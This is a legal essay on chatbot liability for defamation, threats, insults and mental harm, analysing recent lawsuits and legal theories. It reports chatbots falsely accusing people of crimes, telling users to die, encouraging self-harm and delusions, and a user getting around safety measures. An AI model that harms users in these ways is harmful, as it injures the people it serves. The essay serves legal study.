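Her reply is right, because a company can take every reasonable precaution and still know that errors will occur. But the finding of reasonable care rests on the unrebutted testimony of one expert. Another plaintiff might bring an expert to testify that the company could have trained the model to decline questions about people it has no reliable information on. Goldman notes a further problem with measuring care by industry practice. OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the standard by which a court would judge it, and smaller companies may be unable to meet that standard.

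Actual malice is harder to apply because it concerns what somebody knew or suspected. The law professor Nina Brown writes, in a passage AEI quotes, that "even the most sophisticated chatbots lack mental states". The knowledge must therefore belong to a person, and Adams explained that a plaintiff suing an organization must "bring home" actual malice to the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, these are the reporter and editors, who read the story before it appears. Nobody at OpenAI read the embezzlement story before Riehl did, and the company argued that this alone ruled out actual malice. Cason found no evidence that anyone there could have known the output would probably be false.

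On this approach, a company will almost never have actual malice toward the first person its model falsely accuses of a crime. Walters tried to avoid this result by arguing that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. But actual malice requires suspecting that a particular statement is false, not just being aware that the model makes errors.

Starbuck also claims that Google meant to harm him. He says that its AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google answered that he must have manipulated the chatbot into saying so. Adams declined to reject, before discovery, the theory that the system could examine its own design and report on it accurately, "sensational as that theory may be". Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written about AI defamation since the first cases,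 calls such admissions red herrings in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). He doesn't think that a company's AI can make admissions on the company's behalf, or that its output is even evidence of the facts. He is surely right about the evidence, just as Grok's remark about "Elon's recent tweaks" proved little. Internal documents or training data could prove deliberate bias, and Starbuck can look for them in discovery.

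Adams also mentioned that Google's tools had invented sources. Courts have accepted invented sources as a sign of actual malice, but this inference suits human writers much better than language models. A reporter who makes up a source knows it is fake, whereas a model can generate a false citation without anyone at the company knowing.

### When the target has told the company

In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh argues that an AI company's inaction after a complaint could satisfy even the actual malice standard. This could happen if someone alerts the company that its software keeps producing a specific false statement about a person, and the company fails to take "prompt and reasonable steps" to stop it. The company would then know that the statement is false and still let its product make it. For private figures who can prove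 damage, he thinks negligent design could be enough without any notice.

Starbuck complained to Google repeatedly. In December 2023, he publicly asked the company and its chief executive on X to correct statements by Bard, which had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained on X again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, he sent notices that reached Google's legal department. The first of the 22 statements appeared two days after the second notice, and the last appeared more than two months after it.

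Google argued that Starbuck had not disclosed what the notices said, had sent them to lawyers rather than to the engineers who could change the output, and had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams rejected all three arguments for now. She reasoned that the notices might have identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible, who might then have done nothing. She also saw no reason to assume that the legal department has no part in policing the AI's output. She had not seen the notices, and their wording may decide this part of the case.

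The wording matters because a model composes each answer afresh, so a company that knows about one false claim doesn't necessarily know about the next. Four of the 22 statements put Starbuck at the Capitol riot, and a notice denying that claim would be good evidence that the company knew all four were false. It would be poor evidence that the company knew about the shooting claim, which appears only once, at the end of the list. To make a company responsible for every later falsehood, Starbuck would have to show that it knew its tools were unreliable about him in particular. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a Gemini answer describing exactly this tendency, but that evidence has the same weakness as the chatbot's other remarks about itself.

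Another reply to Volokh is that people often deny accusations that are true. American courts don't infer actual malice just because a newspaper printed a story after its subject had denied it. If every denial exposed an AI company to liability, it might remove accurate information about anyone who complained. This is a real danger, but the comparison with newspapers is imperfect. A reporter usually has a source who contradicts the denial, while a chatbot's accusation may have no source at all, and the company can often discover this within minutes by opening the links the chatbot gave. If the links don't work or the pages don't mention the person, the company has good reason to believe the denial.

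Volokh's standard requires reasonable steps, so a filter that stopped most repetitions but not all might be enough. General efforts to reduce hallucination helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but they should count for less once a company has received a specific complaint. Walters had not sent OpenAI one, and Adams gave this as a reason for treating the two cases differently.

Keene may have a clearer argument about notice than Starbuck. He says that an Overview in May 2025 included the claim that he had a life sentence, and that another on June 15, 2026 repeated it and added that he was serving the sentence in Butner, North Carolina. By then Google had been defending his lawsuit over the same claim for at least eight months, so its lawyers must have known about the claim. In his amended complaint of October 14, 2026, he says that false claims continued until at least late September. He has not proved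 any of this, and Google had not responded to the new complaint by October 15, when Bot Mutiny reported on it. A German court in Munich ruled against Google in 2026 over Overviews that Google had left uncorrected after a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International (2026).

For someone who discovers a false claim, a detailed letter to the company is therefore much more useful than a vague complaint on social media. The letter can quote the output, give the question and the date, and explain how to check that the claim is false. If the same claim appears again a month later, the letter and the second transcript together are evidence of what the company knew.

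### What did the claim cost?

Walters admitted under questioning that he had suffered no actual damages and was not seeking any. That left presumed damages, which a court can sometimes award without proof of loss, and punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Cason rejected presumed damages because Walters had conceded that he was unharmed, and punitive damages because Walters had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law requires. Since the supposed embezzlement was a matter of public concern, both would also have required actual malice. Goldman thought Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted he was unharmed.

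The Delaware dispute was over which state's law applies. Delaware recognizes defamation *per se*, under which some grave accusations are so obviously harmful that the plaintiff need not prove a specific financial loss. Starbuck lives in Tennessee, where the state's Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that courts may not presume damage. Google argued that his claim failed under Tennessee law because he had not described any particular harm to his reputation. Adams found that she did not need to choose between the two states' laws, because the Tennessee court had accepted humiliation or emotional distress as sufficient injury in a 2001 decision, and Starbuck had described distress. He says he fears that somebody will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit, that the assassination of the commentator Charlie Kirk worsened this fear, and that he has received death threats.

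So distress can be enough to show damage once a plaintiff establishes publication. But Starbuck still has to connect his distress to what other people read. A prominent activist may receive death threats for many reasons, so he will need evidence to separate the fear Google's tools caused from the fear he would have had anyway.

Wolf River has better evidence of loss. One customer ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 and gave Google's statements as the reason. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Wolf River describes specific lost business worth many hundreds of thousands of dollars. Volokh considers its case considerably stronger than earlier ones because of these specific losses and because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure. It should therefore not have to prove actual malice to recover what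 it lost.

The company's total claim is far larger. It told Google it had lost $24.7 million in 2024 alone, and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The contracts it has identified make up a small part of even the lowest figure. To prove the rest, it would have to show that sales fell because of the Overviews and not, for example, because fewer people were buying solar panels.

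Much of Wolf River's case has been a dispute over whether it belongs in state or federal court. Google moved it from state to federal court in June 2025. Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back on January 9, 2026, because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it, which ran from Wolf River's letter of March 14, 2025. There seems to have been no ruling by late 2026 on whether Google defamed Wolf River, and none in Starbuck's case since July.

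No American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of October 2025, according to PPC Land, which cites the Wall Street Journal. None of the five suits appears to have produced an award since. Cost is one obstacle for ordinary people. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side in *Walters*, plus the expert whom Walters did not rebut. Someone whose only harm is lost sleep and a neighbor's lower opinion probably can't afford to hire an expert, as a contractor that has lost millions can.

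## Is a threat or insult from a chatbot unlawful in itself?

In the invented case, defamation law covers only the accusation of fraud, not the insults or the threat to make the woman regret wasting the chatbot's time. If a former colleague had sent her those messages, she could go to the police or sue, though she might well lose, because American law tolerates a great deal of verbal cruelty. Her position is harder with a chatbot because most of the relevant rules depend on what the speaker intended or knew, and no person wrote the words.

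### Criminal threats

"True threats" of violence are among the few kinds of speech that American governments may punish for their content. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much a speaker must have understood about the threatening nature of his words to be punished for them. From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. In some he hinted that he was watching her, and in one he wrote, "You're not being good for human relations. Die." According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, she had trouble sleeping, stopped walking alone and canceled performances.

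The Colorado courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and a jury convicted the defendant. The U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside. It held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence.

A true threat is a serious expression that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Gemini's "Please die" doesn't meet that definition, although it is very close to Counterman's "Die" and both recipients lost sleep. Counterman had also asked the singer whether that was her in the white Jeep, and he could have turned up at her door. The threat in the invented case comes closer to a true threat, but making someone "regret" something could mean complaining to her boss, so a prosecutor would have trouble with the wording even if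 a human had sent it.

Proving the speaker's state of mind is a bigger obstacle to prosecution. Nobody can put a language model on trial, and no court has treated a model's calculation of likely words as conscious disregard of a risk. The company's engineers and managers didn't know about the message until the user complained. Even if they knew that the model occasionally produces threats, a prosecutor would still have to show that this one was their communication. The people most exposed to prosecution are those who ask a chatbot to make threats, such as a stranger who creates a character with instructions to frighten whoever opens the chat.

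Florida's criminal investigation into ChatGPT's part in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University shows where prosecutors look for evidence of a guilty mind. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Newsday reports that he conceded at a news conference that it is not a person. His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others. OpenAI denies responsibility. Helping a killer is a different offense from making a threat, but a prosecutor would need similar documents for either, because they might show that a particular person at the company knew of the danger and ignored it.

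### Assault

A civil claim for assault requires that the defendant intentionally made someone expect imminent harmful or offensive contact, whether or not the contact occurs. Text on a screen rarely does this. A woman reading a chatbot's threat at her desk, for example, sees nobody approaching her, and the threat concerns some unspecified later time. Under the traditional rule, words alone are not enough unless the circumstances make immediate contact seem likely.

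She would have better reason to be afraid if the chatbot had stated her home address, but that alone wouldn't make contact imminent. She might expect imminent contact if the chatbot told her that a man with a knife was already outside her door and she believed it.

A chatbot that controls a device is more dangerous. If it runs a household robot, and the robot raises its arm while a voice says it will hit the user, she can reasonably expect contact within a second. The same is true if an assistant that controls a moving car announces that it is about to steer into a wall. Her fear would then be the kind that assault requires, but she would still have to prove intent, meaning that the company wanted her to be afraid or knew that her fear was substantially certain. A company that unknowingly sold a faulty robot did neither. If the arm hits her, she has an ordinary physical injury and can sue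 over the company's carelessness or the defective robot instead.

### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

The American claim that best fits cruel words is intentional infliction of emotional distress. Many states follow section 46 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by an organization of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. It requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant intentionally or recklessly caused severe emotional distress through extreme and outrageous conduct.

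These requirements are strict even when the defendant is human. In *Public Finance Corp. v. Davis* (1976), the Illinois Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's comment that the tort doesn't cover "mere insults, indignities, threats, annoyances, petty oppressions or trivialities". The conduct must go "beyond all possible bounds of decency", and malice alone is not enough. The court added that distress is not severe merely because the plaintiff felt fright or horror. A week of poor sleep and one visit to a doctor would probably not be severe enough.

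Ohio's highest court applied the same comment in *Reamsnyder v. Jaskolski*. According to Lexplug, the allegations included a telephone threat to tear someone's face off and a false statement that a rental car had been reported stolen. The court let the claim proceed against one defendant and rejected it against the other. The chatbot's threat to make a user regret something is much vaguer than that telephone threat.

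The Restatement also suggests that conduct is outrageous if an average member of the community, on hearing the facts, would resent whoever did it and exclaim "Outrageous!" Most people would probably react that way to Gemini's message if a human had sent it. If they learned that a program had produced it by chance, they might be just as shocked by the words but feel little resentment against anyone at Google. They would be less forgiving of a company that had read forty similar complaints and done nothing.

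One judge has ruled on a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress in a chatbot case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), Judge Anne Conway dismissed this claim in May 2025 but let most of the suit go ahead. She reasoned that outrageous conduct in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact, and all the boy's interactions took place through his phone and other devices. She also found that the conduct was directed at him rather than at his mother, who was not present.

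An abused user who sued on her own behalf would not have the second problem. The first problem, requiring physical contact, would defeat almost any claim about a chatbot's words, but section 46 itself doesn't require it, and other states don't have to follow Florida.

A vulnerable user might have a better claim. Under the Restatement, conduct can be outrageous because the defendant knows that the victim is especially susceptible to distress. A companion app may have stored months of a user's messages about her depression. If it then tells her to die, her lawyer could argue that the company knew about her condition because the messages are in its records. The company would reply that no employee had read them. A court would have to decide whether storing the messages counts as knowing about her condition.

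### Is it reckless to release a chatbot that sometimes abuses people?

Vendors of widely used chatbots can no longer plausibly call abusive replies unimaginable. At the rate imagined earlier, one abusive reply in a million, the company running a busy service can be almost certain that its chatbot will abuse somebody tomorrow, even though the risk in any single exchange is tiny. For this tort, the Restatement describes recklessness as deliberate disregard of a high probability that distress will follow. Whether the probability is high depends on whether a court considers all users together or only the woman with the spreadsheet.

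Courts have good reason to be wary of inferring intent from the likelihood that someone among many people will be harmed. A company that builds a long bridge may know that an accident will probably kill a worker, but nobody would say that it killed that worker on purpose. The newer *Restatement (Third) of Torts* addresses this problem by treating a defendant's near-certainty of harm as intent only if it concerns a particular victim or a small group of potential victims.

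The Third Restatement's general definition of recklessness is more useful to the woman. A defendant is reckless if it knows of a risk and fails to take a precaution so easy, compared with the danger, that the failure shows indifference. By this standard, releasing a useful chatbot after careful testing is probably not reckless, even if the company expects a few abusive replies. Ignoring forty complaints in a month is much harder to defend, especially if a simple filter would have caught most of the messages.

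The content of the complaints matters as well as their number. A thousand users who were told to "get lost" may all have been annoyed without any suffering severe distress. A dozen reports of messages urging people to kill themselves should worry a company far more.

If an operator instructs its chatbot to humiliate users, it has acted deliberately, and the insults can't be treated as rare errors. But a user who picks a character called "the brutal accountant" has agreed to some rudeness, though not to a threat about her workplace. For the insults to be unlawful, the operator's instructions would have to go well beyond what she could expect.

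### Negligence without a physical injury

A claim for negligence doesn't require intent or recklessness, so the woman could argue that the company was careless. But American courts have long limited negligence claims for purely emotional harm like hers, partly because they fear a flood of minor or invented complaints. The limits differ from state to state.

Many states let a plaintiff sue for emotional distress if the defendant's carelessness put her in immediate danger of bodily harm and the distress resulted from that danger. For example, someone narrowly missed by a falling crane can sue. Some states require physical contact, and others require physical symptoms. A chatbot's message doesn't ordinarily put its reader in physical danger. Courts also disagree about whether lost sleep is a physical symptom, so the user's visit to the doctor would help but might not be enough.

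The rule about danger would fit the household robot with the raised arm well, but not a chatbot with no body that made the same threat, even if the threat upset the user just as much.

An exception covers some activities and relationships in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. The classic examples are wrongly announcing a relative's death by telegram and mishandling a dead body. The exception might cover a company that sells a chatbot as a therapist or loving partner, since the product's main purpose is to affect users' feelings, but probably not a company that sells help with spreadsheets.

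### The lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no lawsuit or judgment anywhere over a chatbot's abuse of its own user where no one died or was physically injured, though a small claim in a state court would be easy to miss. Moen's list covers chatbot-harm cases on federal dockets and attorneys general's websites up to October 25, 2026. At that date, no court had found a chatbot company liable for any death or injury. Garcia's suit and three other family suits against Character Technologies ended in settlements, and the company filed for bankruptcy protection that month.

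The closest case is the Kentucky attorney general's suit against Character Technologies. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that a newly unredacted complaint alleges a chatbot called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. The conversations date from 2025. The company has since added safety measures, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behavior. Even if Kentucky wins, the case may not settle what the insulted user could recover, because the plaintiff is the state, not the user.

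Two other suits concern serious mental harm, but they attribute it to ChatGPT's encouragement rather than hostility. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025), Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, alleges that ChatGPT induced delusions that damaged his finances, reputation and mental health. Tech Justice Law also published a complaint by Jacob Irwin, who alleges that ChatGPT endlessly affirmed his theory of faster-than-light travel. He spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities.

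Irwin's hospital records would be much stronger evidence of injury than a few bad nights. This may explain why nobody seems to have sued over abuse alone. Many American injury lawyers take a share of the damages instead of charging by the hour, so they have little reason to accept a difficult case that might be worth a few thousand dollars.

### Countries where an insult can be a legal wrong

German law helps the woman more, because it treats an insult as an attack on a person's honor. Section 185 of the criminal code makes insult punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison, or up to two years if it is public. An insult can be a crime even if only its target hears it. Prosecutors must prove intent, but they need only show that the speaker realized the words might be insulting and accepted that. German courts also understand an insult as an expression of the speaker's own contempt, and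 a manager who has never heard of the woman has not expressed contempt for her. The criminal law therefore still requires a person who meant the words or adopted them.

A civil claim in Germany requires less. German courts recognize a general right of personality, which covers dignity and honor, and can hold a company liable for violating it through negligence. They award money only for serious violations that nothing else can adequately remedy. They can also order a company to stop, without proof of fault, if it is responsible for the violation and the violation is likely to happen again. Reddy's complaint about the Gemini message would therefore have been more promising in Germany than in Michigan, though he would still have had to connect the message to something Google did or failed to do.

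China's civil code, in force since 2021, protects interests arising from human dignity as well as specific rights such as reputation and likeness. It forbids organizations and individuals from damaging someone's reputation by insulting them. The general protection of dignity better fits an insult that only the user sees, such as the obscene New Year image from Yuanbao. The man in Xi'an would normally have to show that Tencent was at fault, and he could receive money for mental harm only if the harm was serious. A court could order an apology, which Tencent has already made. China's 2026 rule against verbal abuse by chatbots is more direct because it imposes duties on the company.

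In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 forbids a person to pursue a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment. If there is one victim, the conduct must occur on at least two occasions, and ten messages within a few minutes might count as only one. The conduct must also be seriously oppressive, which Yuanbao's "Get lost" is not. The woman would not have to prove that anybody meant to harass her, only that the person responsible ought to have known that the conduct amounted to harassment. She could claim damages for anxiety.

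A company can be responsible for words that a computer produced. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a woman had switched to another energy supplier, but British Gas kept sending her bills and letters threatening to cut off her gas and take her to court. The company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer generated them. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, reasoning that people program computers and enter the information, and let her claim go ahead.

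The case helps a chatbot's user, but its facts differ. British Gas had chosen the wording of its letters in advance, and Ferguson had complained repeatedly. A vendor doesn't choose the wording of a chatbot's threat, so it would help the user to complain after the first one. If the threats continued, the vendor could hardly deny that it ought to have known.

The facts of a current British suit resemble harassment, but the claim relies on other laws. Users of Grok generated sexualized images of Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, including a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". In June 2026 she brought a claim for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law (Stanciuc, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok*, 2026). In its defense, xAI, now called SpaceXSI, argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant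 users' prompts" (Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026). Asato replies that the company admits its system rewrote users' requests and added graphic details. If so, the company's product added content to the users' ideas, which makes it harder to treat the users as the only people who acted.

### Should the law stop asking what the machine intended?

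A chatbot's lack of intent need not defeat a legal claim if the law can judge its words by another standard. Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose one in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They compare an AI program to an agent, someone who acts on another's behalf, but one with no intentions of its own. They argue that the people and companies behind the program should be responsible for the risks it creates.

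Ayres and Balkin suggest two ways for courts to apply a rule that depends on intent to an AI program. A court could presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care, even if a human speaker would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly. They argue that people should generally not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

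Ayres and Balkin also explain why the reasoning in *Counterman* doesn't fit AI. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion requires proof of the speaker's state of mind because people who fear punishment may stay silent even when their speech is lawful. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They accept that the public may have a right to receive a program's output, but they don't think this right justifies applying a test of subjective intent to a program, which has no intent.

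The proposal covers defamation and copyright, but it would work in much the same way for threats. In the invented case, the court would examine how the companies had trained, tested and filtered the chatbot. The woman would have a strong argument for carelessness if the operator had ignored forty complaints, but a weak one if hers was the first abusive reply in a million. Even under the proposal, ordinary insults would not count as outrageous conduct, nor would a week of bad sleep count as severe distress.

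The two methods can also give different results. If a company knows that one reply in a million will be abusive, abuse is a foreseeable consequence of running the chatbot. A court using the first method could presume that the program intended the abuse and hold the company liable however careful it had been, as an employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing. Under the second method, a careful company would not be liable. Ayres and Balkin emphasize reasonable care most, so they would presumably prefer the second result.

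A more serious objection is that if vendors risk liability whenever a reasonable person might feel threatened, they may stop their chatbots from writing convincing villains or criticizing bad manuscripts. How much this matters depends partly on whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's insults. The objection is strongest in criminal law. *Counterman* protected a man who typed hundreds of messages himself, and it would be strange to give less protection to a manager who neither wrote nor saw the threat. The proposal is easier to accept in civil cases, where the usual consequence is that a company pays damages.

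Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to attribute intent to AI conduct. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay separate this question from whether an AI system is a legal person, so humans and institutions could still be the ones who pay. A single outburst during homework would presumably be weak evidence of intent compared with weeks of threats from a companion chatbot whenever the same user tried to leave.

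Both approaches assume that someone can find a responsible human or company. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted by Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human responsible. Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always had human officeholders whom the authorities could question or replace. Finding someone responsible is a minor problem for users of Gemini or Yuanbao, since Google and Tencent are easy to find, but a serious one if the threats come from a freely available model that an anonymous person runs on a rented server.

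*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests designing AI agents to obey human laws. An agent that followed the criminal law as a person must would not send messages like Counterman's. But American law usually allows one person to call another worthless, so a chatbot could obey the law and still send the woman most of those insults.

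## Can the user sue over the chatbot as a defective product?

Reddy compared the Gemini message to an electrical device that starts a fire. Lawyers for people seriously harmed after using chatbots often make a similar argument, because a product claim doesn't require proof that anyone intended the message or knew about it. The plaintiff has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. A user who suffered only abuse may find the injury harder to prove than the defect.

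### Three kinds of defect

American product law recognizes defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful it was. A design defect affects every unit, as when a car's fuel tank tends to burst in minor collisions. A warning defect is a lack of instructions or warnings that would have made the product reasonably safe.

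Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal use. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the danger against the product's usefulness and the cost of making it safer, and plaintiffs usually have to propose a specific safer design. In Michigan, where Reddy was a student, that alternative must be practical and technically feasible, and it must not significantly impair the product's usefulness. Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer-expectation test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). California allows either test, but its courts reserve the consumer-expectation test for dangers that ordinary people can judge from everyday experience.

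### A safer chatbot for the woman with the spreadsheet

A court would probably look for the fault in the chatbot's design, because every user of a given version gets the same model, and that model is built to pick words partly at random. The woman in the invented case could still try to argue that the threat was a manufacturing defect, since no company designs a chatbot to threaten polite customers.

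She would do well under the consumer-expectation test. People who ask a chatbot about a formula expect it to make some mistakes, but they don't expect it to claim to know where they work. Nobody needs to understand neural networks to see this, so it should count as everyday experience even in California. The vendor could reply that abusive chatbots have been in the news since 2023, but knowing about a few notorious incidents doesn't mean expecting one while repairing a spreadsheet.

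For the risk-utility test, she could propose a filter. Before each reply appeared, a second, smaller model would estimate how likely it was to threaten or insult the user. If the estimate was too high, the software would discard the reply and generate another.

Suppose the service answers 100 million harmless questions a day and abuses 100 users. A filter that caught 95% of the abuse would leave five cases a day. If it also stopped one harmless reply in a thousand, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a day, but most of those users would notice only a short delay while the chatbot tried again. The vendor would have to pay to run the second model that does the filtering. The filter might also soften the villains in novelists' drafts, although an operator could relax it when a user asks for fiction. In a spreadsheet tool, it would block almost nothing useful.

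As a second change, the software could have removed the threat from the conversation before the model wrote its next reply. This would have helped with the ten insults that followed, because hostile text makes more of it likely. Neither change would reliably catch the false statement about fraud, which could be polite.

She would still need an expert to show that these changes would have worked, and the expert would need access to the version of the model that threatened her. Walters lost partly because he lacked such evidence.

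A claim that the company failed to warn the user would be weak. She would probably have used the chatbot even if a notice had said it might occasionally abuse her, so the lack of a warning didn't cause the harm. A warning would matter more on a companion app, where it might lead a lonely or depressed person to stay away.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The main American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product comes from a suit Megan Garcia filed in Florida in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a therapist who didn't know about the app attributed his problems to social media, and his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found the phone and asked the character whether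 she wanted him to come home to her. The character said yes, and he killed himself moments later.

This account comes from Garcia's side, and no court has made findings on it. The character was affectionate rather than hostile, so the case is more useful for understanding the law than for understanding what happens in an abusive chat.

Darrow's *Character AI Lawsuit* divides Garcia's product claims into defective design and failure to warn about the mental health risks for minors. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service rather than a product, and that the app's output was protected speech. Judge Anne Conway rejected the service argument on May 21, 2025, and was not prepared to accept the speech argument at that stage.

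Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as the characters' remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design, such as the app's failure to check users' ages and its lack of a way to exclude indecent content. In her Senate testimony that September, Garcia (2025) also criticized a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Conway reasoned that even if conversations had harmed the boy, "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Under the ruling, the app is a product so long as the defect arises from its design and not from ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* Courts had already applied this reasoning to social media addiction, according to Chambers' *Product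 Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), and Conway extended it to a chatbot. A court in Hangzhou, China, has instead treated AI output as a service.

Her distinction is easy to apply to an age check but hard to apply to hostile output. "Please die" is content, but the lack of a filter that would have stopped it is arguably design. Lawyers can recast almost any complaint about a chatbot's words as a complaint about a missing filter. The distinction will mean very little if courts always accept this, but if they never do, product law will not cover the main way a chatbot can hurt someone. A change that ignores what the words express, such as a limit on conversation length, should clearly count as design. The woman's filter is closer to the boundary because it selects replies by their meaning, though it targets abuse of the user and not any opinion.

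The ruling also decided less than some headlines suggested, because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and other judges don't have to follow her. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope about the final outcome, but it also raises the opposite possibility, that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Neither prediction has come true so far. The parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms in January 2026, so Garcia's case won't determine whether the app was defective.

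### Gavalas, Raine and the newer suits

In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google in federal court in California. He alleges that Gemini acted as his son's wife, drew him into a delusion and told him to die so that they could be together. He blames a design that kept Gemini in character even as the delusion became dangerous. Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

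Gemini allegedly urged both Gavalas and Reddy to die, but in different ways. Its message to Reddy was contemptuous and came without warning, while Gavalas's father describes a long, loving relationship with the chatbot in which death was supposed to be a reunion. A filter for insults would probably have missed the messages to Gavalas, so a safer design in that case would recognize a delusion or drop the role when a user is in danger.

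The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They claim defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with their son for months and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company argues that he got around its safety measures in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

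Neither case had produced a finding of liability by October 25, 2026. Everything in the complaints is still an allegation, including the claim that a different design would have saved the two users.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits that week over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. Some of the new plaintiffs are users who survived, including a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*).

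Another case concerns a 13-year-old girl who used Gemini on a Chromebook from her school. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, dates the suit to November 4, 2026. They allege that Gemini diagnosed her with a series of severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress and self-harm from her family. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month. Her claims include defective design, failure to warn and infliction of emotional distress. The case is now in federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

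This suit could produce a ruling on how much a living user can recover for mental harm from a chatbot's design. But her lawyers can point to a bodily injury, the alleged self-harm, and the woman with the spreadsheet has no such injury.

### When the only injury is distress

Strict product liability developed in response to exploding bottles, contaminated food and dangerous machines. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which most states adopted in some form, makes sellers liable for "physical harm" to the user or the user's property. In *Pasquale v. Speed Products Engineering* (1995), a part from a racing car killed a woman while her husband stood next to her. The Illinois Supreme Court applied the Restatement's wording and refused to let him recover for his emotional distress under strict liability.

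In Illinois, a man who saw a product kill his wife could not recover damages for his emotional harm, so a week of bad sleep after an abusive chat will not be enough. Some states are less strict, but plaintiffs there usually still face the limits on emotional harm that apply to negligence claims, so the woman doesn't avoid those limits by suing over a product. If she paid for the chatbot, she may be able to get a refund under contract law.

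When there is a bodily injury, however, damages can include the distress that goes with it. If the threat had startled her so badly that she fell and broke her wrist, she could claim for the wrist and for her suffering. The distinction seems arbitrary, because she would have been just as frightened without the fall.

### Should bodily injury remain a requirement?

Companies and courts have several reasons to keep the injury requirement. Distress is common, varies greatly from person to person and is easy to exaggerate, whereas a broken wrist shows up on an X-ray. Without the requirement, a company might owe money to everyone its product upset, because taking care is little defense under strict liability. The makers of horror films and violent games would worry too, and chatbot vendors might make their products too cautious.

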